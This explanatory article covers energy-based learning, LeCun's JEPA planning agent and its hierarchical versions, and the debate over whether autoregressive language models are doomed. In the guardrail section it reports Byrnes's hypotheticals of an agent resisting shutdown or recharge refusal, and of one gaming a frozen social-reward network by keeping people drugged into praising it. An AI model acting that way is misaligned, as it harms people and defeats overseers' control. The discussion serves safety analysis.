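# Energy-based self-supervised learning as a route to world models and reasoning: the proposals of LeCun and Hinton

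## What an energy function is and how one is trained

An energy-based model is a machine-learning system that answers a question by searching for the answer with the lowest score. The score comes from an energy function, which is learned. It takes a pair, such as a photograph and a caption, or a robot arm's current position and a predicted later one, and returns a single number that is low if the two fit together and high if they do not. The word "energy" comes from statistical physics, where systems tend to settle into low-energy states.

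Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta's FAIR lab, proposes learning energy functions from video and other unlabelled data and using them for prediction, reasoning and planning. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, proposed in November 2022 training each layer of a neural network on its own score, called "goodness". LeCun's proposal is an alternative to models that predict text one word at a time, and Hinton's is an alternative to backpropagation, the algorithm that trains nearly every neural network in use. Both proposals draw on work from the 1980s.

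### Finding the answer with the lowest energy

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard definitions. The energy E(x, y) measures how badly an observed input x matches a possible value of an unknown y. The model's answer is the y with the smallest energy for the given x. If x is an image and y is one of six labels, such as "animal" or "truck", a program can compute all six energies and pick the smallest. If y is a whole sentence or a restored photograph, there are far too many candidates to try them all, so the program has to search for one with low energy.

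An energy is not a probability, although on paper it is easy to turn one into the other. The usual formula is

P(y | x) = exp(−βE(x, y)) / Σ exp(−βE(x, y′))

where β is a positive constant and the sum in the denominator runs over every possible answer y′. The sum makes the probabilities add up to one. With six labels it costs nothing. With images it is hopeless: the number of possible greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, at 256 shades per pixel, has about 24,000 digits. But the denominator is the same for every answer to a given question, so it has no effect on which answer comes out best. A robot that only has to choose between steering left and steering right can do without it.

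Dawid and LeCun (2023) acknowledge in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* that unnormalized energies have arbitrary units, so energies from different models cannot be compared directly, and it is hard to tell from them how uncertain a model is.

If y can vary smoothly, the search can follow the slope of the energy downhill. Take E = (y − 2x)², which is zero whenever y is twice x. Let x = 1, and start from the guess y = 0. The energy is (0 − 2)² = 4. Its slope with respect to y is 2(y − 2x), here −4, which means that the energy falls as y rises. The program moves y against the slope by a fixed fraction of it, the step size. With a step size of 0.25 the first move is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and the search goes on like this:

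| Step | Guess y | Energy | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.0625 | −0.5 |

Each step halves the distance to the right answer, 2, and cuts the energy to a quarter. The energy function scores the guess, and its slope gives the direction in which to improve it. With a step size of 0.5, the search would reach 2 in a single step, and with a step size of 1 it would jump between 0 and 4 forever.

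An ordinary network performs a fixed number of computations between input and output. Energy minimisation is a search, which can run longer on a harder problem, so Dawid and LeCun propose it as a way to build reasoning into neural networks.

A second toy case is the constraint x² + y² = 1, which LeCun and colleagues mention. No function from x to y can express it, because each x strictly between −1 and 1 allows two values of y. The energy E = (x² + y² − 1)² expresses it, giving both y = 0.8 and y = −0.8 zero energy when x = 0.6. A network trained to predict a single y by minimising squared error on equal numbers of both answers will learn to output their average, 0, which does not satisfy the constraint. Dawid and LeCun say this averaging is why networks that predict a single image produce blurry ones. Searching for the y with the lowest energy can also fail, because a search started at exactly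 y = 0 will not move, since the slope there is zero, and a search started anywhere else reaches only the solution on the same side of zero. In larger problems, LeCun and colleagues expect search to give approximate answers that may not have the lowest energy overall.

### Learning from unlabelled data

In these examples the formula for the energy was given. In practice a neural network computes the energy, and training sets the network's weights, the adjustable strengths of the connections between its units. Training changes the weights to lower the loss, which measures how poor the energy function is. After training, the search changes y to lower the energy.

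Self-supervised learning needs no human labels because the system learns by predicting one part or view of its data from another, such as a hidden word from the rest of the sentence or the end of a video from its beginning. Dawid and LeCun estimate that a self-supervised example supplies millions of bits to learn from, while a human-labelled example supplies between 10 and 10,000 and a trial-and-error reward supplies a few at most. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun (2022) describes self-supervised learning as a check on consistency, in which the system gets two video clips and judges how plausible the second is as a continuation of the first. The system does not have to produce the continuation, of which there may be infinitely many.

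Raw pixels work poorly for such a check because two photographs of one kitchen, taken a step apart, differ at almost every pixel. So the system passes each photograph through an encoder, a network that turns its input into a list of numbers called the representation, and compares the two lists. If the lists are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.3), the sum of the squared differences is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, and this distance can serve as the energy of the pair. Training lowers the consistency loss, which is the average of such distances over many pairs of views.

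LeCun hypothesizes that a good deal of knowledge would follow from this. The simplest explanation for how a scene changes when the camera moves is that every point has a distance from the camera, so an encoder whose representations carry over from one viewpoint to the next should learn to represent depth. Learning depth might then lead it to represent objects and the fact that they persist when hidden. The 2022 paper reported no experiment supporting this conjecture about what a model would learn from video.

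### Collapse, and two ways to prevent it

An encoder trained on a consistency loss on its own can minimize the loss without learning anything. Suppose the encoder returns (0, 0) for every photograph. The two kitchen views then agree exactly, and the loss is zero, its lowest possible value. But a kitchen and a beach also agree exactly, because every pair has energy zero. This failure is called collapse, and LeCun and colleagues were already warning of a "collapsed solution" in 2006.

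The toy energy (y − 2x)² cannot collapse, because for any x it is zero at one value of y and higher everywhere else. The ability to accept several answers to one question makes energies attractive, but according to Dawid and LeCun, every model with this ability is open to collapse. Such a model needs something that keeps the energy of wrong answers up while training pushes the energy of right answers down.

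Contrastive training does this with false examples. Alongside two views of one kitchen, the system gets a view of the kitchen paired with a view of a beach, and the loss asks for a gap between their energies:

loss = max(0, m + E(real pair) − E(false pair))

Here m is the required gap between the two energies. With m = 1, a real pair at energy 0.2 and a false one at 0.5 give a loss of 0.7. Training can remove this loss by lowering the real pair's energy or raising the false pair's. A collapsed encoder gives both pairs zero energy, so its loss is 1 and it is no longer a perfect solution. False pairs can come from mismatching real data, from corrupting it, or from the wrong answers to which the model gives the lowest energy.

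Contrastive training raises the energy only where someone has supplied a false example, and in the worst case the number of false examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the representation. Ten points along each dimension make 100 points in two dimensions and ten billion in ten, and representations commonly have hundreds of dimensions. This growth is the main argument against contrastive training in LeCun's 2022 paper.

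The worst case is not typical, however, because real data fill only a small part of the space and well-chosen false examples help a great deal. LeCun's own lecture slides, *Energy-Based Learning* (2021), list several contrastive methods, including MoCo and SimCLR, as successes in image recognition, but note that they need a lot of computation and work only for small representations of about 256 numbers. The slides also count as contrastive the training of BERT, an influential text model from 2018 that learned by filling in masked words. The argument supports a doubt about how much computation contrastive methods need as representations grow.

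LeCun prefers regularisation, which adds a term to the loss that limits how much of the space can have low energy and needs no false examples. VICReg, one method that Dawid and LeCun describe, measures the standard deviation of each component of the representation across a batch of inputs and penalises any component for which it falls below 1. In a collapsed encoder every standard deviation is zero, so every component incurs the full penalty. The encoder could still avoid this penalty by repeating one varying number in every component, so a further penalty discourages components from rising and falling together. LeCun's main design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), relies on regularisation, and later versions push the representations towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. The best way to regularise is less settled. Dawid and LeCun call the choice of how to limit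 the low-energy region the main challenge of the approach, and according to the 2021 slides it is unclear why one popular group of methods does not collapse.

### From Hopfield networks to backpropagation

The Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield popularised in 1982, stores patterns as low points of an energy. Each unit takes the value +1 or −1, and every pair of units shares a symmetric connection. The energy is minus the sum of yᵢwᵢⱼyⱼ over all pairs, where wᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j. Each unit repeatedly switches to whichever value lowers the energy, until the network settles in a stored pattern. Training stores a pattern by strengthening the connections between units that agree in it. This lowers the pattern's energy but does not deliberately raise the energy of other patterns, so, as Dawid and LeCun point out, the network also acquires low points that match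 no stored pattern.

*A Learning Algorithm for Boltzmann Machines* (Ackley, Hinton and Sejnowski, 1985) describes a network with "hidden" units, which the input doesn't set directly and which can represent regularities in the data. The units are noisy, so the network sometimes moves to a state of higher energy and can escape a poor local minimum. Learning has two phases. In the positive phase, the experimenter fixes the visible units to a real example, lets the hidden units settle, and records how often each pair of units is on together. In the negative phase, the network runs without input, and the experimenter records the same frequencies. Each weight then changes in proportion to the first frequency minus the second. The states the network produces in the negative phase serve as false examples, and learning stops when the two frequencies match for every connected pair.

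The learning rule changes each weight using information only from the two units it connects, which was enough in the small tests of 1985. In one test, two groups of four units had to develop a code to communicate through two hidden units. The network learned a code in all 250 runs, after a median of 110 learning cycles, though the slowest run took 1,810. With groups of eight and three hidden units, it learned the full code in 16 of 20 runs, and the median rose to 1,570 cycles. Ackley and colleagues called their own algorithm very slow. Hinton (2007) explains in *Boltzmann Machines* that this is because a large network takes a long time to settle and the learning signal is a small difference between two noisy averages. He addressed this by removing connections within a layer and training one layer at a time, using the activity of each trained layer as the data for the next.

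Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) presented backpropagation, now the standard way to train neural networks, in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. In the forward pass, the computer sends an input through the layers, stores the activity of every unit, and computes the loss. In the backward pass, it goes through the layers in reverse and uses the chain rule to work out how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. Every weight then moves a little in the direction that lowers the loss. According to *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025), the memory for the stored activities grows with the depth and width of the network, and the backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass has ended. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) notes that the method also requires perfect knowledge of the forward computation, since the chain rule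 needs the slope of every operation. Hinton's forward-forward algorithm is an attempt to avoid these requirements. LeCun's proposal, by contrast, depends on backpropagation both to compute the slope of a loss with respect to the weights and to compute the slope of an energy with respect to a guess.

LeCun and colleagues brought these ideas together in their 2006 tutorial. They treated most probabilistic models as special cases of energy-based models, and sorted the common losses by whether they leave a gap between the energies of right and wrong answers. Their examples were mostly recognition tasks, such as reading handwriting or finding faces.

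### World models

LeCun later became interested in energy functions for machines that act, which need a world model. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, defines a world model as one that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an action that an agent imagines taking. The 2022 paper gives the example of a car entering a bend. A system that learns by trial and error may need thousands of attempts to learn that entering too fast ends badly, whereas a human driver can foresee the skid and slow down.

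Engineers have used such models since the 1950s in model predictive control. The controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first, observes the result and plans again. Traditionally people wrote the model's equations by hand, but LeCun wants a network to learn them from observation. The energy of a plan can then be the distance between the state the model predicts and the goal state. The search that moved y from 0 towards 2 now adjusts a sequence of actions instead.

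## LeCun's 2022 design for a machine that plans by minimising energy

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, LeCun's 2022 position paper, combines energy functions and world models into a design for a complete agent. It reports no experiments. LeCun does not claim to be the first to propose the ideas, almost all of which other researchers had already put forward in some form, but he offers a way to fit them together.

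LeCun's design addresses three questions. The first is how a machine can learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it mostly by watching, since trial and error in the real world is expensive and dangerous. He proposes a world model that learns from unlabelled data. The second is how a machine can reason and plan in a way compatible with gradient-based learning, which follows the slope of a loss. He proposes planning by minimising energy. The third is how a machine can represent its perceptions and plans at several levels of detail and over several time scales. He proposes a stack of world models in which the higher ones look further ahead.

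### One decision, module by module

Suppose a self-driving car is following a van towards a fork. The car has to take the right branch, and nothing yet shows which branch the van will take. LeCun's agent would use all six of its modules to decide whether to brake or keep going.

The configurator sets up the other modules for the task, for instance by giving collisions more weight than comfort. The perception module turns the camera images into a representation of the current state. The actor proposes a sequence of actions, such as holding the present speed for three seconds, and the world model predicts the state that would follow each action. The cost module gives each predicted state a cost, and the sum of these costs is the energy of the plan. The actor changes the plan to lower the energy and, when it can't find a better one, carries out the first action. The short-term memory stores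 the states and their costs.

The cost of a state s is a weighted sum of two kinds of term:

C(s) = Σ uᵢ ICᵢ(s) + Σ vⱼ TCⱼ(s)

The IC terms make up the intrinsic cost, which the designers write and training never changes. LeCun's examples for a robot include excessive force on its body, a low battery and dangerous heat, along with social terms such as finding human pain unpleasant. The TC terms make up the critic, a network that learns from the short-term memory to predict the intrinsic cost that will follow a state. If the car was often two metres behind a van shortly before a collision, the critic learns to give that position a high cost, so the agent does not have to simulate the collision each time. The configurator sets the weights u and v.

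### How the JEPA predicts

The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture. Let x be a video clip of the van approaching the fork and y a clip from a few seconds later. One encoder turns x into a representation s_x, and a second encoder turns y into s_y. A predictor then takes s_x and computes a guess at s_y, sometimes with the help of an extra input z. The energy is the distance D between the guess and the real thing:

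E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

LeCun calls z a latent variable, meaning an input that nobody observes and that the system has to infer. It stands for whatever the past does not settle about the future, which here is the branch the van takes. Suppose that a representation is just two numbers, the distance the van has travelled along the road and its distance to the side, and that s_x is (0, 0). With z = 0 the predictor returns (2, −1), a van on the left branch, and with z = 1 it returns (2, 1), a van on the right. The squared distances for three possible later clips are:

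| Where the van is in the later clip | Energy if z = 0 | Energy if z = 1 | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left branch, at (2.1, −0.9) | 0.02 | 3.62 | 0.02 |
| Right branch, at (2, 1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Verge between the branches, at (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The system takes the z that gives the lower energy, so it accepts both branches and rejects the verge. Without z, the predictor would average the two branches and put the van on the verge. Predicting representations does not by itself prevent this averaging. The encoder could avoid it by giving both branches the same representation, leaving out the van's direction, but then the car could not take that direction into account when planning.

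A latent variable can also carry too much information. If z could be any pair of numbers, the predictor could ignore the road and copy z to its output. Every possible clip would then have a z that matched it, and every energy would be zero, which is another form of collapse. When z has only two values, at most two points can have zero energy. LeCun suggests making z discrete, low-dimensional, sparse or noisy, and says it is not clear which will work best. Training therefore has four aims: s_x and s_y should each keep as much information about their clips as possible, s_y should be easy to predict from s_x, and z should carry as little information as possible.

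A JEPA predicts representations because no model can forecast every pixel. LeCun gives the examples of carpet texture, leaves in the wind and ripples on a pond. An encoder can leave out such details, so the predictor doesn't have to guess them. LeCun and Manyika compare this with the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from its temperature and volume without using the position of each molecule. The drawback is that a JEPA cannot easily produce a picture of what it predicts.

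An encoder may also keep what is easy to predict and lose what planning requires. In *H-JEPA* (2026), Zhang, Terver and colleagues, including LeCun, trained a JEPA on DROID, a collection of videos of people steering robot arms in many different places. The surroundings hardly change within a clip, so they are easier to predict than the arm. The encoder kept the surroundings and dropped the arm, and the resulting plans scored zero. The researchers fixed this by adding a training task called inverse dynamics, in which a network has to work out the action that came between two successive representations. The network cannot do this if the encoder has dropped the arm. LeCun had anticipated the problem in 2022, when he suggested adding outputs that predict quantities relevant to the task.

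### Reacting and planning

LeCun gives the agent two ways to act, analogous to the fast and slow thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1 and System 2. In Mode-1, a policy network maps the current state to an action in one pass. For example, the car brakes when the van's brake lights come on. In Mode-2, the agent uses the world model to search for actions, as the car did at the fork.

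Mode-2 is a form of model predictive control, and the car replans often because predictions usually get worse the further ahead they reach. It might plan three seconds ahead but drive for only half a second before planning again. If the van has started to indicate left by then, the new plan takes that into account. Dawid and LeCun explain that, unlike an agent that learns from rewards, this agent knows its cost function and can compute how the cost changes with each action, so it can evaluate an action without trying it in reality.

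The choice is harder when the car can't be sure which way the van will go. Suppose braking has a cost of 1 whatever the van does, because the car arrives later, while keeping speed has a cost of 0 if the van goes left and 10 if it goes right. If the two directions are equally likely, keeping speed has an average cost of 5, so the car should brake. If the van goes left 95% of the time, the average drops to 0.5 and the car should keep its speed. LeCun suggests that the planner might also count the variance of the cost, to limit risk. In the 95% case, the variance for keeping speed is 4.75, so with a weight of 0.2 on variance its score becomes 0.5 + 0.95 = 1.45. Braking has no variance and its score stays at 1, so the car should brake.

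The 95% in this calculation is a probability, although energies were meant to make probabilities unnecessary. LeCun derives it from the penalty that limits z, using the exponential formula that turns energies into probabilities. This takes little computation when z has two values. The number of possible futures is a bigger problem. A two-valued z at each of 20 steps gives more than a million, and the planner has to discard most of them without evaluating them.

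Mode-2 is slow. It can also plan only one complex thing at a time, because LeCun assumes that the agent has a single world model, which the configurator adapts to each task. He proposes training the policy network to reproduce the actions that the search found, so that a skill that once needed planning becomes a reaction. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) applies a similar idea to a hierarchical planner that started each search from 25 to 800 action sequences and improved each of them over 30 to 90 rounds. At the upper end, one level of one plan takes 72,000 runs of the predictor. WARP-JEPA replaces the rounds with a single pass of a network that proposes several plans, then keeps the best one.

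### The hierarchy and how much of it exists

LeCun's hierarchical JEPA (H-JEPA) stacks one JEPA on another to make both short-term and long-term predictions. The lower one predicts the near future in detail. The upper one takes the lower one's representations as input, drops more detail and predicts further ahead. Similarly, a driver can predict the car's exact path for a few seconds. Over half an hour the path depends on traffic lights and other cars, but the driver can still predict the arrival time fairly well. To plan, the upper level searches for a few coarse steps that lead to the goal, and each step becomes a condition that the lower level has to meet. For example, if the goal is to get to the station, one step might be to be on the right branch of the road in ten seconds, and the lower level would plan the steering movements to get there.

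The first open question LeCun listed about his 2022 proposal was whether anyone could build an H-JEPA and train it from video. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026) describes a partial version, which adds a long-range predictor to a short-range one, with both using the same representations, and tests it on a real robot arm. The arm was given one picture of the goal, such as a cup in a new place. Reaching the goal required movements that at first took the arm further from that picture, and a planner with only the short-range predictor, built on the video model V-JEPA 2, failed in all 50 trials with a cup and all 50 with a box. The two-level planner succeeded in 70% of the cup trials and 60% of the box trials. Most of its failures were near misses or errors in judging depth.

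Zhang and colleagues went further in October 2026 and gave each level its own representation, as LeCun had proposed. They trained up to four levels together, each predicting in steps twice as long as those of the level below. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot reached its goal in 18% of tasks with one level, 73% with three and 63% with four. The upper levels retained the robot's position but not the state of its legs, although the researchers had not specified this. Both the multi-level search and the separate representations contributed to the gain. When the researchers planned with only the lowest level of the three-level model, but measured the distance to the goal in the top level's representation, the robot succeeded in 22% of tasks. When they kept the three-level search but made all levels share one representation, the success rate was a little over half of the full model's.

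Results outside the maze were mixed. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the three-level version did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to give the model enough training data. In the manipulation tasks, the upper levels dropped little detail. Zhang and colleagues tested the robot-arm version only by comparing its plans with the paths that human operators had taken, without moving a robot. Their training data also include the robots' actions, so LeCun's question about learning from video alone is still open. Both hierarchical systems take a goal image from a person and minimise the distance to it. Neither has a configurator, a critic or built-in drives, and both predict one future per plan, with no latent variable for the alternatives.

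### Whether the search is reasoning

LeCun uses "reasoning" broadly, for any process that satisfies constraints or lowers an energy. A search that revises a plan to lower its score counts, and it can run longer on a harder problem. The "actions" can be abstract changes from one state to another as well as movements, so the same search might solve problems unrelated to driving. Probabilistic inference and other classical methods already take the form of optimisation, but LeCun leaves open whether optimisation covers every kind of human reasoning. He also admits that the slope of the energy may be of little use for choices with no halfway point, such as left or right at a fork. The actor would then need another method, such as searching a tree of options.

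Planning can fairly be described as minimising energy, but LeCun uses the word for two quantities. The energy of the JEPA is a prediction error, the distance between what the model predicted and what the camera later recorded. The energy of the cost module is how bad a state would be for the agent. During planning there is no later clip to compare with the prediction, so the search lowers only the second energy, for states that the world model has predicted. A low energy then means that the model predicts a good outcome, but it is no evidence that the prediction is correct.

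The score can be a poor measure even of progress. In the ant maze, distances in the lowest-level representation were nearly the same everywhere except close to the goal, so the search had almost no slope to follow from farther away.

People supply much of the cost function by writing its intrinsic terms or choosing the goal image. The rest comes from the critic and from the configurator, which has to break a large task into subgoals. LeCun calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the proposal and does not say how it would learn to do this. This is a large gap in an account of reasoning, because working out which smaller problems to solve is often the hard part. The hierarchical planners partly fill it, since their upper levels find subgoals by search, but the designers or planner settings determine the time between subgoals.

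The search may also find plans that look good only because the model is wrong. Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) addressed this problem in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, training a driving policy inside a world model learned from 45 minutes of motorway recordings. They pointed out that a model can predict anything for situations outside its training data, including a low cost, and that a policy can learn to exploit these errors. Collecting new experience tends to correct the errors, but a model trained on a fixed set of recordings doesn't get that correction. They therefore ran several copies of the model, each with different units randomly switched off, and added a penalty wherever the copies disagreed. The policy trained with the penalty drove substantially better than the one trained without it.

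*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes the same failure in gradient-based planners, and proposes adding the planner's own action sequences to the training data. Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured the failure in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* by stopping the planner after each round of search and carrying out the plan it had at that point. On Wall, a simulated task of getting through a door between two rooms, the predicted cost kept falling as the search went on, but the real success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tried, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted cost was about as low for the plans that failed as for those that worked, so it could not be used to detect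 the failures.

So for these models, searching longer does not reliably improve reasoning. But in the other six combinations the final plan lost at most 8% of the solved problems, and on Wall faulty position labels in the training data caused some of the loss. Tian and colleagues reduced the loss by using inverse dynamics again, this time to infer the actions from the predicted states and penalise any plan whose actions did not match. Success on Wall rose from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

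### The guardrail claim

LeCun argues that an agent of this kind would be easier to control than a language model. His slides for a Harvard talk (LeCun, 2024) call for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". The safety rules would be fixed terms in the intrinsic cost, so the 2022 paper makes that cost immune to training and to outside changes, and warns against letting the configurator adjust it in complicated ways. In a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*, he said that such a system "by construction" cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails.

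The idea is appealing because a rule inside the objective applies to every plan the agent considers, including plans for situations it wasn't trained on. But the formula in the paper doesn't make it impossible to break a rule. Suppose a guardrail adds 100 to the cost of any plan that brings the car within two metres of another vehicle, and each minute of delay adds 1. A plan that breaks the rule and saves two hours has a lower total cost than one that keeps it. To make the rule absolute, the planner would have to reject every plan that breaks it, regardless of the other terms. Even then, the guardrail would check only predicted states. In one of the Wall plans, the model predicted that the agent would reach the goal, but in the simulator the agent ended up on the wrong side of the wall. A rule against being on that side would not have blocked the plan.

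The most detailed objection is *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023) by Steven Byrnes, who works full-time on how to give such agents safe motives. Byrnes argues that LeCun never says what code should go into the intrinsic cost, and that some of his suggestions would make the agent harder to control. An agent with a cost for an empty battery has a reason to make sure that people cannot refuse to recharge it. Pain and curiosity give similar reasons. Byrnes thinks deleting these terms would not help much, because curiosity may be necessary for learning. He also thinks almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that nobody can switch off, a problem that alignment researchers call instrumental convergence.

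Byrnes is no more hopeful about the social terms. LeCun gives few details, so Byrnes supposes that people rate video frames for how much joy, praise and pain they show, a network learns the ratings, and the designers freeze it inside the cost module. The agent might then get an excellent score by strapping people to beds and keeping them on heroin so that they praise it constantly. The frozen network must score scenes unlike any in its training, and the critic must score plans unlike any the agent has tried. Because the search looks for the best score, it also favours plans that score well only because the network or the critic is wrong.

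Tian and colleagues' experiments support the last step of this argument, but only for errors in a world model and on small tasks. Penalising unfamiliar states, as Henaff and colleagues do, is an obvious defence. Byrnes sees some promise in this, but expects the simple versions to stop an agent from learning new things or doing research, which is what people would want a very capable agent to do.

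A commenter under his post objected that the cost module would take the world model's representations as input, not raw video. Byrnes replied that this might make it easier to judge new scenes but would not solve the critic's problem. He added that the representations change as the world model learns, and wondered how a fixed cost module could keep interpreting them correctly.

LeCun has answered critics in general terms. He told TIME that designing guardrails is less difficult than people claim, since it resembles designing laws for humans. He also said that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate. He attributes that wish to the evolution of social species, and gave orangutans as an example of clever animals without it. This second reply does not address Byrnes's argument, in which the agent seeks control because control helps with its other goals. The comparison with laws is more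 relevant, but most people governed by laws already have some kindness and respect for rules, and Byrnes's complaint is that nobody knows how to build those into a machine.

LeCun's better reply is that safety will come from engineering. Nobody would have built the first transatlantic jet and filled it with passengers without testing it, he said, and airliners became safe through decades of careful work. TIME's editors added a note that this trial and error had killed thousands of passengers. Byrnes agrees that a solution probably exists, given that people are sometimes kind. But he worries that researchers could finish the other modules, and perhaps publish them, before anyone knows what to put in the intrinsic cost.

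## LeCun's argument against next-token prediction and the record of language models

LeCun proposes his planning agent as a replacement for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Models that build on their own output in this way are called autoregressive.

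In his 2024 Harvard slides, *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun wrote that autoregressive language models "are doomed". He argued that errors multiply as a text gets longer, that the model spends the same computation on every token, and that text carries too little information about the physical world. He also wrote that these models are not good at reasoning, planning, mathematics or using tools such as calculators.

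### Errors that multiply

Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer about once in 22,000 attempts. The chance of success halves roughly every 700 tokens, or about a page of text. LeCun writes in his slides that this cannot be fixed without a major redesign.

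The algebra is correct. As Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out, it describes a language model only if the error rate is the same at every token, the errors are independent, and no error can ever be repaired. He suggests an alternative in which a text is either on track or off track and can return from the second state to the first. Suppose that a text that has gone wrong has a 1% chance of recovering at each token. In the long run it is on track 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.001), or 91%, of the time, however long it gets:

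| Length in tokens | On track at the end, if errors are permanent | On track at the end, with a 1% chance of recovery per token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 91% |

The 1% is a made-up figure, and Miranda's post proposes an experiment to find out which curve real models follow but reports no results. The table also shows only whether the text is on track when it ends. That is enough for a maths problem, where only the final answer matters. In a contract, a wrong clause on page two remains an error even if the text after it is right, unless the model writes a draft first and then a corrected version.

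The assumption of a constant error rate is also doubtful. According to *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025), errors are concentrated in a few key tokens, while grammar and context almost determine the rest. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has 20 key tokens with a 1% error rate, and the other tokens have an error rate of 0.001%. The whole answer is then correct 81% of the time. An answer ten times as long with only 30 key tokens is correct 67% of the time, whereas extrapolating from the shorter answer at a constant error rate would give 12%. This difference depends on the number of key tokens growing more slowly than the text. According to the paper, it should, but that may not hold for every task.

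*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) formalizes the argument by assuming that each prompt has a single correct response, though most questions have many. The paper also distinguishes how a model writes from what it can express. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. A perfect next-token predictor would therefore write perfect texts, so any failures come from the small errors of real models.

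Some researchers still defend the pessimistic version of the argument. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) proves that quality declines with length, but it assumes that extending two texts never brings them closer together, which rules out later tokens undoing an error. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) argues that a model cannot undo an early mistake by itself, because every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next. The mistaken token does stay in the input, but the model can write "that is wrong, since 17 does not divide 398" and continue from there, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* describes such corrections as routine.

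LeCun has retreated somewhat from the formula. By September 2025, his slides for a seminar at New York University qualified it with "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The slides for his April 2026 lecture at Brown University, *World Models* (2026), omit it, but they describe his own world model as autoregressive when it plans several steps ahead, feeding each predicted state back in to predict the next. If multiplying errors are a reason to give up on an architecture, they count against his too.

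### Spending more computation on harder questions

A language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce a token, so answering "yes" takes the same amount of computation whether the question is if 7 is odd or if a 40-page proof is valid. LeCun concludes that it cannot really reason. In a September 2026 keynote at the computer vision conference ECCV, which Leiphone published in Chinese, he said that no reasoning or thinking happens inside the network when it produces a single token.

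LeCun is right about a single token, but a model can use many. In a chain of thought, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. To multiply 17 by 24, it can write 17 × 20 = 340, then 17 × 4 = 68, then 408. Each token takes another full pass through the network, so a problem that needs 50,000 tokens of working gets 50,000 passes, and each written result is available to all later passes. If the model had written 17 × 4 = 58 and reached 398, it could divide 398 by 17, see that the result is not a whole number, and redo the step.

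Models learn to do this well through reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem, say, 16 times, and training makes the tokens of the attempts that reach the correct answer more probable. Nobody has to write out the correct reasoning. Over many problems, the model checks its results and abandons poor approaches more often, because attempts that do so succeed more often.

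A checker is also useful after training. If a model solves a problem in 20% of its attempts, 20 independent attempts will include at least one correct solution 98.8% of the time, and a checker can pick it out. In mathematics the checker can be Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows. Miranda therefore thinks the important comparison is between autoregressive models with a checker and those without one.

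This is close to what LeCun wants from an energy function, since both methods revise an answer until it gets a good score. They differ in where the score comes from. Lean checks proofs reliably, so a longer search cannot end in a false proof, whereas the planners that Tian and colleagues tested could get worse with more search. But Lean gives no gradient to guide the search, and most questions have no such checker. As LeCun told Manyika, programs and proofs can be checked automatically, but more often a human has to judge. Energy-based language models are an attempt to fill this gap by learning the score from data.

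LeCun has two answers to all this. In an interview in *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble, whose fund has invested in his company, that chain of thought is a very inefficient way to approach reasoning. That could well be true, but it is only a claim about efficiency, and he gave no figure that a rival method would have to beat. He also told Manyika that there is no search in a "pure LLM", and that systems which generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure. By that definition, no success by such a system can count against his argument, but the argument also no longer covers many of the systems people use.

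### Mathematics and unfamiliar puzzles in 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, Retraction Watch reported that month. The model had been given about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so it solved or made progress on about one in eleven. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

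A sign error is the kind of slip that LeCun's formula describes, and this one shows that models still make them. But suppose that each manuscript runs to 10,000 tokens and that only those three contained a fatal error. The formula would then imply an error rate of about one in 2.4 million tokens. Either the model makes almost no errors or, much more plausibly, it makes many and repairs or discards them before it finishes. The manuscripts cover only the problems on which the model made progress, so they overstate how often a long argument comes out right. Still, telling a good attempt from a bad one is itself a way of recovering from errors.

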